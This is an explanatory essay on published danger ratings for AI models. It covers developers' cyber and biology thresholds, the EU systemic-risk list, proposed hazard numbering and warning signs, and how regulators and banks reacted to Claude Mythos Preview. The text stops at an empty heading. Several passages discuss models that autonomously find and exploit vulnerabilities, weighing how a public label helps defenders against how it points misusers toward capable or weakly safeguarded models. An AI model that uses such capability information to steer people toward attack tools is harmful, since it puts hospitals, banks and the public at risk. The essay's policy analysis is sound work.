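# Public Danger Labels for AI Models: Warning Responders Without Helping Misusers

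## What a public danger label is and who would read it

A public danger label is a published rating of how dangerous a named AI model's capabilities are. AI has no common system of such labels, but some developers already publish something similar. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its new model Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level for cybersecurity on its own scale. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that this level means Astra can, given the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

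A hospital network administrator who reads that announcement learns that attackers may soon find flaws faster, and she can patch sooner. Someone who wants to break into the hospital learns which model to try to get. OpenAI cannot publicly warn the administrator without also informing the attacker. Whether dangerous models should carry public labels, and what the labels should contain, depends largely on how much each reader gains.

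### Hazard, risk and capability

A hazard is a source of possible harm, while risk also depends on how likely and how large the harm is. A drum of acid is the same hazard in a locked storeroom as on a school bus, but the risk is much greater on the bus.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes much the same distinction for AI. Testers assess the hazard by looking at what a model can do. To judge how likely harm is, they also have to look at the model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do with its abilities. For misuse, the likelihood also depends on how many people want to do harm and how many of them can get access to the model.

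A dangerous capability is something a model can do that would materially help cause serious harm, such as assisting a biological or cyber attack. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, deception and the ability of a model to spread copies of itself. Its rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm (roughly, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage), assuming that somebody misuses it or that the model itself misbehaves. Because of that assumption, a grade that follows the rule measures the hazard without estimating the risk, which also depends on how likely the harm is.

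Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help, such as refusals, filters and checks on who may have access. They lower the risk but don't remove the hazard, because anyone who gets past them can still use the capability.

*AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, uses "hazard" differently, to categorize the content of chatbot answers. Its makers note that they did not develop the categories to assess the risk of actual harm. A model could do well on such a test by reliably declining to answer and still deserve a high danger grade.

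### Four things people confuse with a danger label

The AI label that most people have seen marks content. Orban's *Warning Sign "CREATED WITH AI"* offers a free sign that anyone may put on AI-made images or videos, and mentions that TikTok lets people apply a similar tag when they upload. Such a sign belongs even on a holiday picture from a harmless image generator, so a responder (anyone whose job is to prevent, contain or treat the harm) could infer nothing from it about what the model can do.

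Consumer warnings about chatbots are closer in tone to a danger label. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *AI needs a warning label before it's too late* proposes an equivalent of the "black box" warning on American prescription drugs, with visible notices about confident falsehoods, scams, deepfakes and help with harmful requests. Every AI product would carry the notice, which is intended for parents and older people who use these products. A danger label, by contrast, distinguishes one model from another, and the people it protects may never use the model.

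Developers also publish technical documentation with their models, above all the system card, a long report on tests and safeguards. OpenAI (2026) keeps a log of later changes in its card for Astra, with September entries for updated alignment tests and a new appendix on agents that run on the model. On 30 October the company corrected a biology score from 61.6% to 59.2%, because the testers had left web search on for Astra but off for the comparison models. This detail is useful to specialists, but hardly anyone else will work through it. Astra's card does contain a danger grade, and a label would put that one line where a non-specialist could find it.

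Incident reports, finally, concern events. Under a draft federal bill that the AI company Anthropic has shared with members of the US Congress, developers would release public reports on new models and, as a separate duty, report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that also deals with events, sorting news stories into incidents and hazards. A note on the OECD's *US Considers Export Controls on Advanced AI Models to Prevent Misuse* (2024) classifies a story about armed forces and language models on the basis that no harm had yet occurred, though serious harm was plausible. A model can receive the top danger grade without having been involved in any incident or hazard.

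### Five choices in designing a label

The designer of a danger label has to decide what to label, which danger the label covers, what scale it uses, who issues it and where people see it.

It is hard to decide whether a danger label should apply to a model's weights (the trained parameters that determine how it works) or to the product built on them, because products with the same weights can behave differently. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development, to approved organisations only. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that it has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, with no added training data or further tuning. The two differ in how much they will answer and in who may use them. A label on the weights would not show these differences, so a product label would have to. GovAI's *Managing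 Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* similarly criticises biological evaluations for concentrating on the standard public release, when versions for vetted customers may have a materially different risk profile. Altered copies are even harder to label, because anyone can download an open-weight model, change it and upload it under a new name, and the copy will lack the original label unless somebody adds it.

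Which danger a label covers matters because one model can have different ratings in different fields. OpenAI rates GPT-Rosalind-6 "Critical" for cybersecurity but "High", one level lower, for biology and chemistry. If a single label showed only the highest rating, a poison centre would receive a warning that only network defenders can use.

A scale needs a set of grades and the level of capability at which each higher grade begins. Developers' own danger levels are the main existing examples. They are hard to compare because, as GovAI points out, developers use different biological test methods, baselines and reporting formats, so "High" from one company may not mean the same as "High" from another. A scale can also be coarse on purpose. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that developers might tell one another only that a model had passed a certain threshold, and set the thresholds high to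 avoid sharing detailed information.

A model's developer, an outside tester or a government could issue the label. OpenAI grades its own models. The company Gray Swan runs new releases through its own safety tests and posts the results for each model in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which held 78 model reports in early December 2026. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US proposal, objects that companies now decide for themselves which models are dangerous, and proposes that federal standards, energy, defence, intelligence and health bodies set common hazard levels.

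Who reads the label also depends on where it appears. A company announcement reaches journalists and people who follow AI. A notice on the download page reaches everyone who is about to take a copy, including anyone who plans to misuse it. A mark inside the model's files might stay with the copies if nobody removes it, but only people who already have a copy would see it.

### Grade, safeguards and name

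A label can identify a model, give its level of capability and describe the state of its safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra included the model's name, the Critical level and an account of strengthened protections on one page. Publishers don't have to release all three facts together, and much of the disagreement over labels is about which ones to release.

A grader could easily confuse a model's capability with its safeguards, as GPT-Rosalind-6 and Astra show. On a set of questions about biological risk, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% and Astra refused 29.2%, according to OpenAI figures reported by Infobae. GPT-Rosalind-6 answered 78.3% correctly and Astra 63.3%, with refusals counted as wrong. The two share the same weights, so the 15-point gap can hardly reflect a difference in knowledge; Astra just refuses more questions. OpenAI therefore also calculates a score that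 counts every refusal as correct. GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 85.0% on that measure, above the 80% that OpenAI treats as indicative of High capability. Counting refusals as correct probably overstates the model's capability, but overstating seems better than understating in a hazard grade.

Information about safeguards also goes out of date, which the grade mostly doesn't. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested models on 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless, and found that the same model could respond differently to the same prompts on different days. It now repeats the test regularly. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) covers about a month. Most models' results barely changed in that time, but one model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to 57% in early November. A label that described safeguards would need a date and someone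 to keep it current.

Naming the model in a warning shows readers where to find the dangerous capability. The warning "A model now in use can find and exploit unknown flaws without guidance" would give the hospital's administrator most of her reason to hurry, even without the name. If she knew the name, she could also ask her suppliers whether they use that model. An attacker could do little with the warning until he knew the name. If he also learned from the label that the model's safeguards were weak, he would have more reason to start with that model than with any other.

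### The readers

Fire crews, ambulance staff, poison centres and public-health offices treat burns, poisonings and infections the same way whichever model helped to cause them. They could use a danger grade to decide what kinds of emergency to train and stock for, but they would probably have little use for the model's name.

Network defenders and the programmers who maintain widely used software, by contrast, can remove a weakness before anyone attacks it. OpenAI seems to have had them in mind in August 2026, when it was not yet sure of Astra's grade and said only that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. It said it wanted to be transparent with "the public and the safety and security communities".

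Gatekeepers control a step that an attacker has to complete. DNA synthesis firms, for example, make DNA to order and can refuse an order. Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* includes a report on new rules that the United States imposed on such orders to deter bioterrorism. Sites that host models for download are also gatekeepers. Of all responders, they have the clearest need for a label that names the model, because they can't restrict a model without knowing which one it is.

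The remaining readers are misusers, people or groups who want to use a model to cause harm. They vary as much as responders do. A well-funded team can test models itself and may learn little from a label, while a loner who doesn't know the field could save weeks by reading one. Researchers call this kind of danger an information hazard, a risk created by the spread of true information.

Emergency services face a further difficulty, because an AI model's label may not be present where the danger is. Labels on physical goods mostly avoid this problem. A rail tank car that derails still carries its placard, and a chemical drum carries its pictogram. In 2007 the International Atomic Energy Agency introduced a symbol for sealed radioactive sources, which sometimes go missing, to warn anyone who finds one to get away. In each case the label is on the dangerous object, so someone who knows nothing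 else about it can act on what they see.

Responders usually can't tell from the harm which AI model was involved. The model runs in a data centre or on somebody's laptop, while hospital staff see only a patient or a screen that no longer works. Investigators may not even manage to establish who was behind an attack. Homeland Security Newswire quotes a summary of work by the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, which finds the field still not fully ready to determine responsibility for the next biological attack. Knowing the culprit would not by itself reveal which software he had used. A defender who catches an AI agent at work on her own network may be able to identify the model behind it, but a model's label can help responders mostly before an attack, while they are preparing.

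### Three cases: closed, open and obscure

How these considerations balance depends on the model, and three cases cover most of the range.

Case A is a closed frontier model with restricted access, meaning that it is among the most capable models in existence and is available only through its developer's service, to users the developer picks. Examples are GPT-Rosalind-6 and Gemini 4 Argon, which Google withheld from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A misuser who learns the name of such a model still has to get past the access checks, and the developer can tighten those checks or withdraw the model. However, TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports that representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic told a British parliamentary committee that they would act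 on convincing evidence of danger, but that they do not always control a model when another company makes it available.

Case B is a capable open-weight general model, a chatbot or agent whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Nobody can recall the copies, and anyone who has one can change its safeguards, so a statement about the safeguards at release describes only the original model. Such models tend to be well publicized, so people already know their names, and a label would add the danger grade.

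Case C is a little-known biological tool that anyone can download for free. Biological tools are specialised models trained on biological data, and some of them produce DNA and RNA sequences rather than text, as a researcher explains in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026). Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index*, treats them as a different threat surface from language models. Many are harmless. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) sets aside many defensive and analytic tools and concentrates on those that contribute materially to biological design and engineering, especially when an AI agent operates them. Identifying the worrying ones takes expert work. The research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience did some of it in a Global Risk Index, and RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* follows on from that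 index. A DNA synthesis firm or a hosting site could use the findings, but few people outside the specialism have heard of these tools, so a public list naming those with high grades would also help misusers find them.

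## Graded markings for AI models, proposed and in use

Several schemes already grade AI models by how dangerous they are, but hardly any are meant to warn outsiders. Developers use their danger levels to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. The European Union has a legal category for risky models that imposes extra duties on their makers. These grades were not written for responders, which explains many of the schemes' gaps.

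### What carries the mark

Early proposals were for signs placed on objects. In *Warning Signs for Tomorrow*, the futurist Anders Sandberg drew symbols for technologies that mostly did not exist yet, such as antimatter containers and self-replicating devices. His sign for autonomous devices, which may start acting at any time, combines a square for the device, an eye for some form of intelligence and an arrow for action. He also drew signs for systems that evolve freely and for systems that might undergo a "hard takeoff", rapidly becoming smarter and more capable. A blog post, *Warning* (2020), has a similar sketch for robots that look dormant but could move at any moment.

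These signs are meant for a reader standing next to the machine. That is reasonable for a factory robot, but a language model's sign has to go on a web page, in a file or in a register.

Computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed "Hazardous Intelligent Software" as a hazard category for software. The term is a keyword of *Leakproofing the Singularity Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem* (2012), his paper on confining dangerous AI. *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) quotes his earlier definition. Hazardous software is software designed for malicious purposes, such as viruses and spyware, and it becomes Hazardous Intelligent Software if it ever gains the abilities of a truly intelligent system.

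That definition depends on what the maker intended, so it would leave out most of the models that now cause concern, such as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did not build to break into hospitals. A danger label has to depend on what a model can do. Yampolskiy's own taxonomy supports this. He sorts dangerous systems by the cause of the danger and by whether it arose before or after deployment, and he includes the case of a well-behaved system that becomes dangerous only because somebody hacks it or gives it harmful orders.

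*Blueprints of Trust*, a paper by engineers at the software company Red Hat (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), proposes numbering individual safety problems in AI systems instead of marking whole models. The idea comes from computer security, where each publicly known vulnerability gets a CVE number (for "Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures") so that people discussing a flaw know they mean the same one. An identifier such as ASH-2025-0023 would consist of the letters ASH, for "AI Safety Hazard", the year of discovery and a running number.

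In their example, users of an imaginary health chatbot discover that asking about celebrity wellness trends can produce plausible but dangerously wrong medical advice. The developer's safety team gives the problem the number ASH-2025-0142. Engineers make a separate filter more sensitive to celebrity names in medical questions and add an instruction to refer users who ask such questions to a human professional. The developer then publishes a new version of the system's documentation that includes the number and a summary of the repair. A poison centre that had treated people after such advice could quote the number to the developer and ask whether the repaired version was already in use when they received it.

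Hazard numbers work for flaws that somebody can repair, but a dangerous capability usually isn't that kind of flaw. A model that finds security holes is doing what its developer trained it to do, and defenders want it to keep doing so. An ASH number also includes no grade, so ASH-2025-0023 could stand for a nuisance or a catastrophe. Hazard numbers could record particular safeguard failures alongside a danger label, but they could not replace it.

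### Which dangers have grades

At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, the leading AI companies committed to setting thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate countermeasures, and each then wrote its own. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the thresholds of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All three companies track cyber attacks, biological weapons and the automation of AI research, but they differ in what they count and in which of these areas they have set thresholds.

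OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. Under its April 2025 wording, a model is High in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working on a larger scale. It can do so by running whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or by automatically finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities.

A model can also reach Critical in either of two ways. It can find and exploit unknown flaws without guidance, as OpenAI described when it announced Astra's grade, or it can devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking a well-protected target when a person has supplied only a general goal. The word "Critical" covers both abilities, but a hospital's network administrator should respond to them differently. She should install patches faster if a model finds unknown flaws, but patching may not help much against new strategies, and she would do better to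 watch her network for unusual behaviour.

Anthropic began with AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories. A laboratory's biosafety level specifies precautions, such as sealed cabinets and airlocks, and Anthropic's levels came to do much the same. In May 2025 the company applied level 3 protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, before it had established whether the model's capabilities required them. Outsiders could therefore learn from the label "level 3" how Anthropic was protecting the model, but not what the model could do. For chemical and biological weapons, the company now uses two capability thresholds, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones.

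Anthropic has no such threshold for cyber attacks. An earlier version of its policy listed them as a possible danger but left the threshold for later, because the company did not know where to set it. According to Anterola and colleagues, the February 2026 version dropped the category, although Anthropic still tests its models for cyber abilities. A network defender who looked up an Anthropic model under that policy would find no cyber grade, however capable the model was, and might assume the risk was low. Any public scheme would therefore need a separate mark for "not graded".

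Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Under its September 2025 framework, a model reaches the cyber level when it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Anterola and colleagues consider this harm roughly equivalent to that of OpenAI's High level. OpenAI's Critical level has no counterpart at the other two companies.

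Thresholds for automated AI research are of little use on a danger label because a poison centre or a DNA synthesis firm could do nothing with the information. These thresholds concern how much a model speeds up the development of further models, which may turn out to be the most important of the three dangers.

### How the scales measure danger

Sandberg kept the size of a danger separate from its type and proposed a numerical scale for it. His level is, in effect, a logarithm of the share of humanity under threat:

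level = −log₁₀ (people threatened ÷ all people)

Level 0 dangers threaten everyone, Level 1 dangers about a tenth of humanity, Level 2 dangers one person in a hundred, and so on to Level 9, which covers individuals and small groups. Level 10 is for dangers that threaten no people but something else of value, such as the biosphere or the economy. Sandberg liked the effect of a countdown, though he noted that people might find it more natural if bigger numbers meant bigger dangers.

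Current definitions of catastrophe in AI policy rank low in severity on this scale. The tens of thousands of deaths that Shevlane and colleagues counted as extreme harm are near Level 5, given a world population of about 8.2 billion. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets a lower bar of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage. Fifty people correspond to Level 8. A cyber attack that destroyed a billion dollars and hurt nobody would get Level 10, the mildest mark, so network defenders would need a different scale, though Sandberg's could work for pandemics.

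Sandberg also considered a coloured border showing the probability that the danger comes true if someone ignores the sign, with red for 10%, orange for 1%, yellow for 0.1% and so on through the spectrum. This would turn a hazard sign into a risk sign. He had doubts, because people might read "just a 1% chance" as permission. Misuse makes the colour even harder to choose, because the chance that somebody misuses a model depends on who gets hold of it and can change within a day, whereas the chance that a drum of acid leaks is fairly stable.

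*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an expert meeting at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, offers four sample tiers, "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable", and leaves open where each should begin. A model's tier depends on expected harm, which combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. In one illustration, an 85% chance of fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of serious harm might both be acceptable, but both might be unacceptable at 95% and 5%.

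To put a model in a tier, an assessor has to trace how its capabilities could lead to harm and estimate how able the likely attackers are. Developers know little about terrorists, so Caputo and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to estimate attackers' abilities. They think cybersecurity is the most promising place to start, because people already report attacks through established systems and small AI-assisted attacks will probably come before large ones. Where assessors can't put numbers on the risk, they would use written scenarios. A model would be in the top tier if a harmful scenario could fully happen, and in a lower tier if only parts of it could. If scenarios don't work either, assessors would grade the model by capability alone.

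Regulators ultimately care about expected harm, so the Oxford tiers seem better than any scale of pure capability for decisions about release. They are awkward as public danger labels because safeguards can move a model into a lower tier. A closed model with good filters might count as acceptable until misusers got around the filters, and responders would be warned only afterward. The memo also says that nobody should deploy a system whose risks remain unacceptable after every countermeasure. If companies followed that rule, the worst mark would mostly go to models that the public could not obtain.

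### One model under three sets of rules

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, shows how much the companies' rules can differ. In tests, it completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same month, completed them in two of ten, and no model from before 2026 had ever done so.

Mythos Preview would probably be rated High under OpenAI's wording, because completing an intrusion from start to finish is the kind of automation that level describes. A grader would still have to decide whether the simulated network in the test counts as reasonably well protected. The test alone would not justify a Critical rating, since it doesn't show whether the model can find unknown flaws in important hardened systems. Anthropic's February 2026 policy gives the model no cyber grade.

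Google DeepMind's wording requires an estimate of harm. Anterola and colleagues calculate it for each type of attack with a simple product:

expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose attackers attempt one kind of intrusion 10,000 times a year, succeed 1% of the time and do $2 million of damage with each success. The expected harm is $200 million a year. If a model raises their success rate to 4%, it adds $600 million, bringing the total to $800 million. If it also attracts enough newcomers to quadruple the number of attempts, the total is $3.2 billion, of which the model has added $3 billion. If the number of attempts instead stays the same and access checks cut the attackers' use of the model to a tenth, it adds only about $60 million. The model has the same abilities and the same OpenAI grade in all three cases. DeepMind gives no figure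 for "severe scale". If the threshold were $1 billion a year and DeepMind counted the effect of access checks, only the case with the newcomers would qualify.

Figures meant to be more realistic give much larger totals. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime does about $500 billion of damage a year worldwide, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Under their central assumptions, a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add less than $1 billion of damage a year only if its exposure to attackers fell to about 1.5% of the level under unrestricted public access. This implies that unrestricted public access would add about $67 billion a year. Starting from $100 billion of existing damage, the same arithmetic gives about $13 billion.

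These totals are very rough. Anterola and colleagues say they chose the attack volumes, success rates and access factors themselves, for illustration. Their totals also add up a year of separate attacks, whereas the billion dollars in SB 53 applies to a single incident. A weaker claim seems solid: public access to such a model could do damage far above a billion dollars, and strict access limits might keep it below.

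One model could be High by OpenAI's wording, ungraded under Anthropic's policy, and above or below DeepMind's level depending on who can use it. A scale based on outcomes would raise a model's grade when somebody posted its weights online, even though the model itself had not changed. A capability scale like OpenAI's seems the better starting point for a public label, because its grades would not go out of date whenever a developer changed its access rules. Responders would then need to find out separately whether the model is open or closed, which is usually easy.

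### A shared threshold for cyber attacks

Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum to make grades comparable, though companies could still set stricter thresholds. The lowest step on their cyber scale depends on one observable fact, whether a model can complete the 32-step network attack at all. Higher steps would cover discovering vulnerabilities without human guidance and breaking into well-protected targets from start to finish.

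They chose "at all" over a success rate such as 5% because people will argue less about a boundary between none and some. They also worry that one lucky run could decide the grade, so they would have testers fix the number of attempts in advance and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval, the range of success rates compatible with the result. For two successes in ten attempts, the range is about 3% to 56%. A model would cross the threshold if the lower end of its range was above zero.

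This remedy does not work as written, because the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson interval is above zero whenever there is at least one success. For one success in ten attempts it is about 0.25%, so a single lucky run would still trigger the grade. If the lower end had to exceed 1%, a model would need two successes in ten to trigger it, which is closer to what Anterola and colleagues seem to want.

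Another difficulty is that test results depend on how much computation the tester uses. Models got up to 59% further in the simulated attack when testers raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model processes, and the improvement showed no sign of levelling off. A model that fails all ten attempts on one budget might succeed on a larger one. Anterola and colleagues therefore make a fixed budget of 100 million tokens part of the threshold. This makes models comparable, but an attacker with enough money could use a larger budget than the testers did, and the grade would then understate the danger. A label should probably state the budget, or its designers should at least choose a generous one.

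The lowest step would also hardly distinguish between leading models by the end of 2026, since GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had both passed it by April. The step for discovering vulnerabilities raises the question of whether to label individual models or the systems that combine them. Anterola and colleagues cite TitanCA, a set of cooperating AI agents that found 203 confirmed and previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software. Such a system may be able to do more than any model in it, so a model's grade could understate what the system can do.

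Anterola and colleagues applied the same formula to biology but set no threshold, because they concluded that the public evidence was too limited to support a number. The companies do have biological grades, but nobody can yet convert them into a common unit, though this is roughly possible for cyber attacks.

### Who assigns the grade

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each grade their own models. They have good access to the models and can test them before release, but they often rely on private tests, so outsiders have trouble checking whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anterola and colleagues fear a race to the bottom, because a company with strict thresholds will feel pressure to loosen them when a competitor's are weaker. Their fear is plausible, but OpenAI did give Astra its highest cyber grade, even though the grade obliged the company to strengthen its safeguards.

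Existing law does little to make the grades uniform. Under SB 53, California can penalise a developer for failing to follow its own safety framework, but there is no shared standard to enforce, so companies with high and low thresholds can both comply. Caputo and colleagues describe how much risk is acceptable as a political question that governments have so far left to the companies.

In the European Union, a public body makes the decision. The EU's AI Act has a category for models with especially powerful capabilities, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Under *Article 52*, as it appeared on the European Commission's website in July 2026, a developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that its model will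 meet it. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, but if the Commission rejects the argument, the model counts as one with systemic risk.

The Commission can designate a model without waiting for a notification, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, using criteria in an annex to the Act. A developer that disagrees with such a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Paragraph 6 of the article requires the Commission to ensure that a list of all these models is published and to keep it up to date, but sets no date for the first edition.

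This is the closest of the schemes to an official public register of dangerous models, but it would make a weak danger label. The list has a single category, so it doesn't distinguish a model that barely meets the condition from one that far exceeds it. "Systemic risk" covers every kind of danger, so neither a network defender nor a public-health office could tell from it whether to be concerned. Training computation is easy to count but only loosely related to danger. A specialised biological tool trained with a tiny fraction of 10²⁵ operations can be hazardous, and it may not be a general-purpose model.

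The same weaknesses make the list fairly harmless. Training on that scale costs so much that most models above the threshold are likely to be famous already, and the list will mostly miss the obscure tools it could draw attention to.

Nobody has a good way to grade small models. Sidhpurwala and colleagues report that Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, held more than 1.7 million models by mid-2025, and that over half of the repositories had incomplete documentation. Someone who doesn't describe a model at all is unlikely to publish a careful danger grade for it. Sidhpurwala and colleagues would let each system's builder assign hazard numbers until a central organisation exists. They admit that this could lead to overlapping numbers and confusion, and prefer it only to having no numbers. Builders could also grade danger provisionally, but a wrong grade would do more damage than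 a duplicate number. RAND's index of biological tools, which uses traffic-light colours, avoids this problem by having outside experts assign the grades, but they can cover only a small part of the available tools.

### Where readers would find the mark

Some proposals would make the mark readable by machines instead of placing it only in an announcement or a system card. Sandberg suggested radio tags on dangerous objects, so that a person with a "danger detector" would notice a hazard before seeing the sign. For software, Sidhpurwala and colleagues want documentation that both programs and people can read. A company could then set its computers to refuse any AI system whose file shows a hazard with no countermeasure. Similarly, a hosting site could use danger grades to automatically hold back any model above a certain level until someone had reviewed it. Such a mark would reach gatekeepers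 when they can act, and few other people would look at it.

Part of a record can also be public while the rest is secret. Sidhpurwala and colleagues would publish the general description of a hazard and give the details of how to exploit it only to trusted recipients. The European list has a narrower exception. Article 52 protects trade secrets and other confidential business information, but its paragraph on the list does not mention information that could help a misuser.

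No one seems to have designed AI model markings for fire crews, ambulance staff or poison centres. The most similar-looking symbol comes from the project around the robot artist Ai-Da. blooloop's *Ai-Da launches universal symbol for artificial intelligence* describes free designs with traffic-light colours that indicate whether AI is beneficial or dangerous, but they go on images, texts and recordings, not on models.

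Sandberg's most complete sign would show the type of danger, its level and an instruction under the symbol. His example of an instruction is "DO NOT MESS WITH". No current AI grade includes one. OpenAI's "Critical" and the European "systemic risk" come with detailed duties for developers but no instruction for anyone else. A fire officer who learned that a model was rated High in biology would still have to work out what to do.

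The table compares the schemes by what triggers a grade, who issues it, whether it names the model and who can read it.

| Scheme | What triggers the grade | Who issues it | Does it name the model? | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's High and Critical | A capability, such as automating whole cyber attacks | OpenAI | Yes | Anyone |
| Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 | Help with known (CB-1) or novel (CB-2) chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic | Yes | Anyone |
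| Google DeepMind's critical capability levels | For cyber attacks, enough help to add severe expected harm | Google DeepMind | Yes, in its reports on models | Anyone |
| EU list of models with systemic risk | Powerful capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations, or a decision by the Commission | European Commission | Yes | Anyone, once the list is public |
| Oxford risk tiers (proposal) | Expected harm, after safeguards | Undecided, according to Caputo and colleagues | Undecided | The public, at least in outline |
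| Common cyber threshold (proposal) | Completing a simulated 32-step network attack | Outside testers could check it, but Anterola and colleagues find no body that could enforce it | Yes, in test results | Anyone, if testers publish |
| AI Safety Hazard numbers (proposal) | Discovery of a particular flaw; no grade | The system's builder, until Sidhpurwala and colleagues get a central body | Yes, with the version | Anyone for the summary, trusted recipients for exploit details |
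| Signs by Sandberg (proposal) | Type of technology and share of humanity under threat | Undecided | No, only the type | Anyone near the object |

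## The argument that labels help responders

It seems obvious that people who know about a danger can prepare for it. Applied to AI models, though, the argument needs five premises, and some of them are shaky. Suppose a developer publishes a top cybersecurity grade for a new model and the hospital's network administrator reads it. The label protects her hospital only if:

1. she did not already know what she read there;
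2. the grade is accurate enough to act on;
3. she reads it early enough;
4. she then does something that she would not have done anyway;
5. a private message could not have achieved the same.

If any of these is false, the label is no use to her, though it may still help a different responder.

Much of the evidence comes from the weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model received no cyber grade under Anthropic's policy, so strictly speaking it had no danger label. But Anthropic publicly named the model and described its danger, while hardly anyone could use it. Most responders were therefore in roughly the same position as if they had only a label.

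### The reaction to Mythos Preview

Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave only selected organisations access to the model, through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to City AM's *Wall Street chiefs summoned over ‘nightmare’ Anthropic cyber threat*, these organisations included Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and the programme aimed to strengthen critical systems before similar tools became widely available.

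Governments reacted within weeks. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and other large banks and urged them to improve their defences. The Croatian outlet Bug reported in *Uzbuna među europskim i svjetskim regulatorima zbog Anthropica* that the Bank of England consulted the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on cyber defence, and that South Korea's Financial Services Commission held an emergency meeting with banks and insurers.

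On 29 April Canada's bank regulator, OSFI, emailed the technology, security and risk chiefs of banks and insurers. It warned that models "such as Anthropic Claude Mythos" leave much less time to deal with risks. Stanciuc (2026), in *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks*, points out that regulators do not usually name products.

By mid-May, large American banks with access to the model were sometimes taking days to fix flaws that they might earlier have left for weeks, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026). One source said there were several hundred to thousands of vulnerabilities ranked low to moderate. The model was good at combining minor weaknesses into a serious one, so the banks could no longer safely leave the minor ones alone. The large banks shared what they learned with smaller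 banks that had no access.

The European Central Bank (ECB) called the banks it supervises to a special meeting on 26 May. European banks had no access to Mythos Preview, but Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory board, said this was "not an excuse for inaction" (The Irish Times, *ECB summons banks to urge them to fix flaws*, 2026). American regulators, by contrast, had set no formal expectations by the end of May, according to *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026).

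This is weaker evidence for public warnings than it looks, because the clearest change in behaviour was at the American banks, which had the model. They could use it to find out which of their own systems to repair, which nobody can learn from a label. The Canadian and European banks were closer to the administrator's position. Their regulators plainly took the warning seriously, but there is much less evidence on how quickly those banks patched their systems. Mythos Preview also got far more press than an ordinary grade on an ordinary model would.

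### What responders already know

A label on a model as famous as Mythos Preview would have added little to the news. Any bank security chief who read OSFI's email had probably heard of the model already.

Responders may know that a model exists without knowing how dangerous it is, however, and even specialists misjudge the danger. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security than its earlier tests and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into the network in every completed run, while the slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the speed of progress surprised the institute.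 If the people who build the tests did not expect such fast progress, a hospital administrator could hardly have inferred it from the news.

So for well-known models, the grade is the useful part of a label. A DNA synthesis firm would learn the most from labels on obscure biological tools, because it may not know the tools' names or their dangers.

### Errors in the grade

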